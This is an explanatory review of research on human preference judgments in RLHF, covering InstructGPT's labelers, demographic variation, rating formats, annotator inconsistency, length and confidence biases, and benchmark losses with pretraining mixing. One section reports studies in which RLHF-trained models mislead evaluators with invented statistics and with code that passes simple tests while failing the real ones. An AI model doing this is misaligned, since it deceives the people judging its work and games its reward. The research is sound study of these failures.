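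The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, after a four-part screening. Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and ranked several outputs for each of a set of customers' prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and a grade of 6 on the written answers, though the final selection was subjective.

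Ouyang and colleagues asked the last question because the law prevented them from hiring by demographic group, and they wanted a team that could collectively recognize text that would offend many kinds of people. But a labeler who says she can recognize speech that would hurt a group is no substitute for a member of that group. They suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority, the preferences of labelers from that minority might deserve more weight.

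Nineteen of the InstructGPT labelers answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, most came from the United States or Southeast Asia, and they were fairly evenly split between men and women. In the summarization study, 21 labelers answered a similar survey. Of these, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, 62% were women, and more than 80% had a university degree. Both surveys were optional and covered only part of each team, so they give at best a rough picture of who the labelers were.

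Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to human values in general. The researchers influenced the labelers through the instructions they wrote and the questions they answered in a shared chat room. They also doubt that any single model could satisfy everyone, and suggest models that particular groups could adapt to their own values.

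### Labelers who supplied no training data

A model trained on 40 people's choices could have learned their personal quirks. Held-out labelers, who produced none of the training data and did not take the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did, which is some evidence against this.

They also agreed with each other more often than the training labelers did (77.3% compared with 72.6%). The 95% intervals are about 1.5 points either way, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference. Their pairs may have been easier to judge, or they may have relied on simple rules that are easy to share. Screening the training labelers for sensitivity to offense may also have produced a group that noticed more things to disagree about. Under the error model, a true win rate of 80% would appear as about 70% with the training labelers and 72% with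 the other group, so the extra agreement alone should have changed the win rates very little.

In a second test, the researchers divided their labelers into five groups. They trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the left-out group. Guessing would achieve 50%, so about seven-eighths of the models' advantage over guessing carried over to new people.

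Both tests make it unlikely that InstructGPT's success depended on a few labelers' quirks, but they provide much less evidence about people outside this workforce. The held-out labelers came from the same two vendors as the others, and the five groups had all passed the same screening and read the same instructions. Neither test could detect a preference common to the whole workforce, such as a liking for a certain tone. Ouyang and colleagues called the first experiment preliminary and wanted to see how the models would perform with broader groups of users.

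### Differences between demographic groups

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) has since compared the preferences of different groups directly, in a much larger evaluation called HUMAINE. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain judged 28 models. The researchers work at Prolific, which recruits people for studies like this one, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. They recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chose a winner or a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities.

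Petrova and colleagues then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties and adjusts each model's score separately for each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons of that age.

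Ranks can exaggerate such differences because many of the lower-placed models were statistically indistinguishable, and a tiny change in preference could move one of them several places. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should affect the rankings about equally whether people are sorted by age, ethnicity or politics. The larger shifts by age are therefore probably real.

The design can't show whether older people judge differently, because participants chose their own topics. A model could do badly with older users because they asked about things it handled poorly. The reason hardly matters to a company choosing a model for older customers, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know whether younger labelers can stand in for older ones. The design also yields no agreement rate, since no two people judged the same conversation.

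Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and it also led among the older groups in both countries. A clear winner can therefore stay first when the judges change, even if the ranking below it shifts. Likewise, a more varied set of labelers would probably still have preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, which it beat 85% of the time. A narrow lead measured with labelers who were mostly under 35 is less likely to hold with other judges.

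How often judges can tell models apart depends on the question they are asked. Only about 10% of HUMAINE's participants called a tie when choosing an overall winner, but 65% did so on trust, ethics and safety. With that many ties, each counted as half a win, a model that won all the remaining comparisons would have a win rate of only 67.5%. Petrova and colleagues think that ordinary conversations rarely bring out differences in safety, and recommend tests built around sensitive topics instead. Age had a smaller effect, with overall ties rising from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest.

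### Ratings and choices by the same people

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the usual assumption that choices are more consistent than ratings. They used 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and 720 pairs of responses from the Anthropic data that Yeh and colleagues studied. Two people rated both responses in each pair from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, chose the better response or said they had no preference.

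When the researchers converted the ratings into choices, counting equal ratings as no preference, two annotators agreed 54% of the time. When annotators chose between the responses directly, agreement rose only to 59%. Both figures are below OpenAI's 73%, but these annotators had three possible answers, and people guessing in the same proportions would agree about 36% of the time. In the direct comparisons, the two annotators picked opposite responses in 19% of cases. When both had a preference, they therefore agreed between 68% and 76% of the time, depending on how much their "no preference" answers overlapped. That range includes OpenAI's figure, even though the annotators were students with only an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions.

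The format changed individual choices more than it changed the agreement rate. An annotator's direct choice matched the choice implied by that person's own ratings only 60% of the time, hardly more often than it matched another annotator's direct choice. Many of the mismatches involved a tie, however, and people reversed their own preference between formats in only 12% of cases, compared with the 19% in which two people opposed each other. Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format did so in the other, so a pair that divides people isn't necessarily ambiguous in itself.

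Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found even less consistency between formats in *Peering Through Preferences*. For 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, human ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons gave different results 59% of the time. Here too, most mismatches involved a tie.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
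| Different ratings, but a tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Guessing in the same proportions would match about 33% of the time, so 40.6% is weak agreement. Bansal and colleagues collected the ratings and the comparisons independently, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between annotators. Dsouza and Kovatchev avoided this problem by using the same people for both formats. In the Alpaca study, inconsistent results were more common when the two responses were close in quality, as expected if small considerations decide such cases.

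Whether people rate responses or compare them can also change how large an improvement looks. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca, and measured win rates against DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, on 553 instructions. When people compared responses directly, plain Alpaca won 33.9% of the time. Selecting responses with the ratings-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and using the comparison-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings-trained model raised the win rate by 5 points and the comparison-trained one by about 4.

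Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favors the model selected with feedback in that format. The evidence for a complete reversal is weak, since a one-point difference on 553 instructions could easily be due to chance. But the gain from training on comparisons was more than twice as large under one format as under the other. InstructGPT's labelers ranked outputs for both training and the final test, so its win rates may be somewhat higher than they would have been in a test based on ratings.

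### When the same person answers differently

Even when the format stays the same, people don't always repeat their answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers don't reflect any preference. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later.

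Ghafouri and colleagues divide labelers' answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but must answer anyway. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from careless reading. The remaining answers express genuine preferences, which should stay fairly stable over time and across different wordings.

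To look for unstable answers, the researchers searched PRISM, a set of people's ratings of chatbot responses, for cases in which someone had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 (20%) of the 683 pairs they found, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Forty-four of these involved exactly the same prompt and response. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences, including the answer about West.

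Those proportions describe only the one-fifth of repeated ratings that changed by 15 points or more. The data are also ratings, and an unstable rating doesn't imply an unstable choice. A person with no fixed idea of how many points a greeting deserves might still prefer a friendly greeting to a rude one every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but are more concerned about judgments of harm, political neutrality and other contested values.

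One study of harm judgments used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. Among prompts the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing.

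The less consistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency had been random noise, it should have largely averaged out. But part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so their consistency isn't evidence of better judgment. Removing annotators with varied scores could then raise the average without making it more accurate.

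Ghafouri and colleagues agree that the error model could be extended with a separate error rate for each annotator and each item, but argue that different types of answer need different remedies. An answer with no opinion behind it should count for little or nothing, while a badly worded question needs rewriting. Their own consistency checks would also miss labelers who interpret the same question differently. If one labeler always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both would look reliable, and a researcher would record their disagreement as a difference in preferences even though they had answered different questions.

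Labelers who answer without having a preference may distort win rates only slightly. If they choose at random on some pairs, those pairs pull the result towards 50% and don't favor either model. Preferences that depend on wording or presentation are a more serious problem, because a model can win by consistently producing the kind of answer that the presentation favors. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

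## Length, confidence and error: what experiments show judges reward

Judges who share a bias can agree with each other and still be wrong. For example, five judges who never check facts will all approve the same false claims.

Researchers can't detect this problem from an agreement rate, so they need other evidence of which answers are right. They can use questions with known answers, or check a sample of outputs more carefully than the judges did. They can also change one property of an output, such as its tone, and see whether the verdicts change.

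### Which errors lower a score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well an overall quality score reflects the errors in an output. They collected 900 texts, some written by four instruction-trained models and some by people. The tasks were to summarize a news article, describe a product for sale or explain how to do something. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it refused a reasonable request, ignored a required format, contained a factual error or misrepresented material in the request.

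The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. A refusal lowered it by 0.95 points and a formatting error by 0.76, but a factual error lowered it by only 0.35 and misrepresenting the request by only 0.21. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and self-contradiction, had no measurable effect. These errors were rare, and the method, Lasso regression, pulls the weights of rare errors towards zero, so they may still matter to judges. Rarity doesn't explain the low weight for factual errors, which crowdworkers reported more often than refusals.

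A large penalty for refusals is reasonable because a refusal gives the user nothing. The penalty for bad formatting is harder to justify, since it is twice as large as the one for a false statement. One likely reason is that bad formatting takes less effort to notice. Anyone can see that a list is missing, but readers have to check a date in a fluent paragraph to find out that it is false, and nobody had asked the first group to check.

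Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found a similar pattern in other data in *LFQA-HP-1M*. They gathered 1.3 million human choices between long answers, mostly inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. For a sample of about 5,000 pairs, they scored both answers on nine qualities, mainly with automatic tools, and tested which differences predicted people's choices. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors, while factual accuracy had only a moderate influence. This is only modest support for the finding, because automatic tools measure accuracy imperfectly, which would make it look less influential than it is.

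An obvious remedy is to ask about errors separately, as Hosking's team did with its second group, but those answers weren't fully independent of overall impressions either. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a text that the same model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly rated these texts below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time. They also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, though answering the wrong request doesn't make a text false or inconsistent. People who had decided that a text was bad apparently expected to find other faults in it.

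The second group gave its overall scores after answering the error questions, and those scores tracked the errors more closely than the first group's did. A short checklist is therefore an easy way to make judges give more weight to particular faults, provided they can detect them.

### Confident and cautious answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the outputs by adding a hidden instruction to each request, telling the model to answer cautiously, authoritatively, in simple words or in technical language. They compared the results with outputs produced without one. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the 1,500 outputs, which again came from instruction-trained models. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error.

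The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex and technical | 4.4% | 18.6% |

With no added instruction, crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. In the first experiment, crowdworkers had agreed with each other reasonably well about factual errors (0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but much of that agreement may have come from missing the same errors.

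Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, although the researchers found about as many there as anywhere else. Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious outputs, but the researchers found the fewest there, probably because these outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers labelled 300 outputs, about 60 per instruction, so each of their percentages has a margin of error of roughly ten points. They also knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Even so, the difference between 5 missed errors per 100 cautious outputs and 22 per 100 authoritative ones is a little too large to attribute comfortably to chance.

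Tone affected overall quality scores too. Outputs with no added instruction averaged 3.75 out of 5, authoritative ones 3.84 and cautious ones 2.95. Some of the penalty for caution was deserved, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. At 0.95 points per refusal, the extra refusals would account for about 0.2 of the 0.8-point drop, or somewhat more if the regression understates the effect of a refusal. Most of the rest presumably comes from the hesitant tone and from answers with less content.

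If people reward a confident tone, training on their preferences should make models more confident. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B, which was fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The two models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the researchers call this result preliminary. They also cite Command as evidence that high ratings don't require an assertive tone.

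Suggested remedies are to use trained, well-paid annotators or to combine several people's judgments carefully. Training could help if it teaches annotators to check claims. Adding votes from people who respond to tone in the same way would make the result more precise but no less biased.

### Wrong answers that judges accept

A tone added by instruction is artificial. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder to recognize. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, based on the QuALITY dataset, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, based on the APPS set of programming problems, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests.

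People judged whether outputs were correct, without knowing whether they came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, after dismissing candidates who did poorly in training or simply agreed with the model. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

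The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models. The general one learned from votes in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots' answers, and the task-specific one learned from people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY passages. For programming, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. In the table, "approval" is the share of outputs that evaluators judged correct, "verdicts wrong" is how often they were mistaken, and "false acceptance" is how often they approved a wrong output.

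| Training reward | Change in approval | Verdicts wrong, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators of the reading task were wrong more than half the time. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model answered correctly. Both versions got about 100 questions wrong in each case, so each increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points.

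Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF, averaging 558 seconds instead of 540. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF. When the researchers trained models with true correctness as the reward, correctness improved and false acceptance rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

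Evaluators' explanations show what persuaded them. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often switched sides halfway through or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and included invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Wrong programs had more tangled logic after RLHF, which made them harder to read, but they passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the program written by the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the problem's tests, and its clear layout let evaluators find the fault. The program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the problem's tests but every test that the evaluators tried.

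The evaluators' verdicts on programs also correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). The crude reward, based on two easy tests, predicted the verdicts better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59.

These evaluators judged one output at a time rather than choosing between two. Seeing a correct answer beside a wrong one might expose the error. But if both are wrong, like the answers counted in the false-acceptance figures, evaluators would probably prefer the more convincing one, and a model could raise its win rate without becoming more accurate.

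More time would very likely help with the reading task. Three minutes is enough to read about a fifth of the passage at an ordinary pace, and the dataset's answer key comes from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But the researchers didn't vary the time allowed, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Expertise may help less. The evaluators in the programming task were experienced in Python and could run the code, but they still approved nearly half of the RLHF model's wrong programs.

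### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training was much less ordinary than Wen's team had claimed. On the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the text. The model being trained received only the first part of each passage, which the software cut to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and classified 86% to 88% of the cut passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

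A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn more reward mainly by arguing better for a guess. The critics noticed the problem because their own rerun produced models that each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

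In a reply published with the forum version of the critique, Wen's team defended both choices. They argued that popular RLHF software commonly truncates long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second argument has some merit, since real labelers do judge claims they can't verify. But the original paper described its training as standard practice and didn't mention either limitation. The human evaluators could also consult the passage for up to three minutes, while the reward model had no access to it.

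The critics go too far in attributing the harmful pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, entirely to the missing text. When they cut the text again in their own test, accuracy didn't fall, so the newer model or the changed prompts must also have made a difference. And the problem that Wen and colleagues describe, in which arguments become more persuasive while accuracy stays the same, doesn't require accuracy to fall.

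Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people found the improved model's remaining errors more convincing than before. A model can become more accurate overall and also more persuasive when wrong. Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three cases. In programming, the software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of the effect there.

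The original experiment is still good evidence that people can approve of a model more often without the model becoming more accurate, and that they may not notice. It is weak evidence of how often normal RLHF has this result. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their results suggest that this incentive is weaker when the model has the information to answer correctly and its reward model can check the answer.

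### When longer answers win

Judges can see how long a response is without checking anything it says. In the summarization study, a rule that always chose the longer summary agreed with labelers slightly more often than chance on Reddit posts, and by a wider margin on news articles.

Even a weak length effect can mislead researchers studying something else. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) investigated whether people prefer answers that resemble human writing. They trained a language model on human-written answers, then scored other answers by how much this training raised their probability under the model.

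The researchers tested the scores on three sets of human preferences: Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons of long answers, and SHP, a collection of Reddit answers ranked by votes. They measured how well the scores predicted preferences with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen preferred answer scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores predicted preferences only weakly. When the researchers compared only answers whose lengths fell within the same ten-word range, the scores either did no better than chance or tended to be higher for the rejected answers.

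People sometimes have good reason to prefer longer answers. A set of instructions that omits a step is worse than one that includes it, and the complete version will usually be longer. In the data that Jahan's team analyzed, completeness was one of the two best predictors of people's choices. The preference for length is a bias when extra words add nothing the reader wants but still win the answer votes. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive, which suggests that people notice obvious padding. Unnecessary sentences are harder to penalize when they are fluent and relevant.

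Longer answers can also gain an unfair advantage when judges miss errors. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 2% chance of being false. An answer with 10 claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance. If judges notice only one false claim in five, they will find an error in about 4% of the shorter answers and 8% of the longer ones. Doubling the length therefore raises the chance of an error by 15 points but the chance that judges notice one by only 4, and judges can see all the additional information.

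Longer answers may be better, so researchers can't solve the problem by removing the effect of length altogether. They can compare answers of similar length, as Yuan's team did, or adjust the win rate statistically, as in the Reddit summarization study, to see how much of a lead remains at equal length. Neither method shows whether the extra length was useful. To find out, researchers would need to ask judges what the extra sentences added, or give them a task that depends on the answer and see whether they do it better with the longer answer.

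### Invented content and hedging in InstructGPT

On tasks where the prompt supplied the source text, InstructGPT's labelers marked invented content in 21% of its outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. Labelers can check these outputs against the prompt without searching for outside facts, so this label should be more reliable than a general judgment of truthfulness.

People don't always use a source, even when they have it in front of them. Hosking and colleagues also asked crowdworkers whether outputs misrepresented material in the request. In outputs generated without any added instruction, crowdworkers found this error 5.0% of the time and the researchers found it 15.2% of the time. In authoritative outputs, crowdworkers found it 2.6% of the time and the researchers 19.3%. The crowdworkers' count fell from about a third of the researchers' count to about a seventh. A change that large could halve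 the reported rate of invention with no real improvement.

InstructGPT's labelers had passed a screening test, and its outputs came from ordinary requests that didn't tell the model to sound authoritative. The drop from 41% to 21% is therefore probably mostly real, though the true difference may be somewhat more or less than 20 points. Having people with plenty of time carefully recheck a few hundred outputs from each model would settle the question fairly cheaply.

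In the InstructGPT paper's chart of these labels, which combines models of different sizes, the SFT models invented content less often than the PPO models, yet labelers preferred the PPO models' outputs overall. Reinforcement learning from human preferences thus seems to have made outputs more popular with labelers but somewhat less faithful to their source texts.

This doesn't prove that labelers rewarded invention. The overall preference covers every kind of request, including stories and brainstorming, while the invented-content label covers only tasks with a source text. On those tasks, labelers may have liked the SFT outputs just as much. Length could also matter, since the SFT models learned from short demonstrations and a short summary has less room for made-up details. Helpfulness also took priority over truthfulness in the training comparisons, so a fuller answer with one invented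 detail could beat a sparse, accurate one. Ouyang and colleagues didn't publish win rates for the source-text tasks alone, split by whether each output contained invented content, which would help separate these explanations.

InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the answer depended on several factors, including the ripeness of the pumpkin. The researchers had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. They suspect that labelers therefore favored hedged answers and that the reward model learned to do the same. The paper gives examples of this hedging but doesn't measure how common it was.

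Hosking's crowdworkers, who had no such instruction, marked cautious answers down. Instructions can evidently change which tone judges reward, but tone doesn't show whether an answer is right. Ideally, a model would hedge when it is likely to be wrong and answer plainly otherwise. Labelers can reward that behavior, rather than just the tone, only if they know the answer or have time to look it up.

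## Benchmark losses after RLHF and the mixing of pretraining gradients

A win rate covers only the prompts in the test, so even careful judges won't notice if a model becomes much worse at a task that rarely appears there. Ouyang and colleagues found such losses when they ran their models on public benchmarks. After RLHF, GPT-3 was worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. The team wanted to avoid one partly because it gives developers a reason to use models trained without RLHF.

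### What GPT-3 lost

The table gives scores for the 175B models. The first number in each cell is the score without worked examples in the prompt, and the second is the score with several. "PPO" is RLHF without pretraining text, and PPO-ptx is the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
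| DROP (F1) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

Without examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored 20.6 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 14.8 points below on translation. The drop on HellaSwag was only 3.8 points, but that test has 10,042 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

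Some scores rose after RLHF. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from a passage, the PPO model got 70.4% right and GPT-3 got 56.3%. The ROUGE-L scores for summarization are unusable. The paper reports identical scores for news and Reddit summaries for all 12 models, so at least one of the two rows is almost certainly a copying error.

Part of the loss may come from the form of the answers, since a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose F1 points even when it is right. Worked examples, which show the model what form to use, cut the PPO model's deficit on DROP from 14.5 points to 7.5 and removed the SFT model's deficit. On SQuADv2 and translation, the PPO model's deficit shrank only slightly, to 17.8 and 13.4 points, so the form of the answers probably does not explain the whole loss on those tasks.

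The SQuADv2 prompt adds a further complication by telling the model to reply "Not in background" when the passage doesn't contain the answer. A model that has learned to be helpful may try to answer anyway and score zero on that question. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show how often this happened, but the published table combines them.

### Why the win rate missed the loss

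Labelers preferred the outputs of PPO and PPO-ptx about equally often, although the largest PPO and PPO-ptx models scored 16 points apart on SQuADv2. These results are compatible because customers rarely asked for what the benchmarks test. Questions about a supplied text made up 2.6% of customers' prompts. More than 96% of the training data was in English, so translation requests must have been rare too.

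If the PPO model's win rate against the baseline fell from 70% to 30% on questions about a supplied text and stayed the same on everything else, its overall win rate would fall by about one point, half the published margin of error. The same loss is easy to detect with SQuADv2, which contains 11,873 questions of this one type.

The equal win rates were a fair summary for the customers in the test, most of whom would never have noticed the difference, but a poor guide for anyone planning to use the model for other work. The benchmarks are similarly limited, because the researchers could find losses only on the dozen or so tasks they tried.

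### The PPO-ptx objective

OpenAI's repair was to keep training the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. PPO-ptx maximizes

average of [r − β · log(P / P₀)] + γ · average of [log P(pretraining text)]

The first average covers the model's own answers to customers' prompts, and the second covers passages drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data.

The expression in brackets is the usual RLHF reward, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

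The researchers set β, the weight of the penalty, to 0.02. Suppose the model in training is 22,000 times as likely to write an answer as the model it started from. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is 0.2. Differences in reward are log odds, so labelers would choose an answer whose reward is 0.2 higher than another's 55% of the time. A small gain in reward can therefore offset the penalty for a very large change in probability.

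The last term is the log-likelihood of pretraining text, which measures how well the model predicts each successive token of a passage. GPT-3's original training maximized the same quantity. The term uses neither the reward model nor customers' prompts. Setting γ to zero reduces the formula to plain PPO.

### One update

Pretraining text enters the process before reinforcement learning begins, because OpenAI mixed 10% pretraining data into the supervised training of the starting model.

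In each round of reinforcement learning, the software draws 512 customer prompts and the model writes an answer to each. The reward model scores the answers, and the software subtracts the KL penalty token by token. It then splits the answers at random into eight groups of 64 and trains the model on one group at a time.

For each group, the software first computes the PPO gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights so that high-reward answers become more likely. PPO removes the incentive to move any token's probability more than 20% from its value at the start of the round. The software then uses 512 pretraining passages, eight for each answer in the group, to compute a second gradient that would make such passages more likely. It multiplies this gradient by 27.8, the chosen value of γ, adds it to the first, and updates the weights using the sum.

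In this sum, a change that improves answers partly cancels out if it makes French text harder to predict, but keeps its full size if it has no effect on the prediction of ordinary text. The two gradients come from quantities on different scales, so the value 27.8 doesn't mean that pretraining matters 28 times as much as reward.

The full run covered 256,000 answers in 500 rounds and 4,000 updates. It used about 31,000 distinct prompts, so the model answered each about eight times. The model also trained on roughly two million pretraining passages.

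This extra text doubled the training time. With four passages per answer instead of eight, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text during training. Using 32 gave better human ratings in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long. Besides its benefit to benchmark scores, mixing made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Every plain PPO run on the two smaller models failed above a certain learning rate.

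### Tuning the two weights

Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for γ on the 1.3B model and reported that any value of 20 or more reversed the performance losses on DROP and SQuADv2. Raising γ lowered the reward on prompts outside the training set, but labelers' ratings on the 1-to-7 scale hardly depended on its exact value.

The final 1.3B models' scores only partly support the claim of recovery. With worked examples, mixing raised the SQuADv2 score from 48.1 to 58.3, close to GPT-3's 58.9. Without examples, the score barely changed, from 45.4 for PPO to 45.5 for PPO-ptx, and stayed below GPT-3's 52.0. On DROP, mixing recovered about 60% of the loss with examples and none of it without them. At this size, mixing in pretraining text seems to have restored the model's ability to copy a demonstrated pattern more than its ability to answer questions without examples.

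The researchers also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could reverse the benchmark losses without pretraining gradients. They set γ to zero and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered. In these runs the penalty measured distance from the original GPT-3. Measuring it from the SFT model gave similar results.

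The most likely reason that mixing in pretraining gradients works better than raising the KL coefficient β is that the KL penalty depends only on the answers the model writes to the training prompts. The experiments don't test this explanation directly. If hardly any of those prompts ask for a translation, the model can get worse at translating with almost no increase in the penalty. A very large β mainly forces the model to answer customers' requests the way GPT-3 would, and labelers disliked those answers. Pretraining text covers many more subjects and languages, so forgetting them directly lowers the log-likelihood term.

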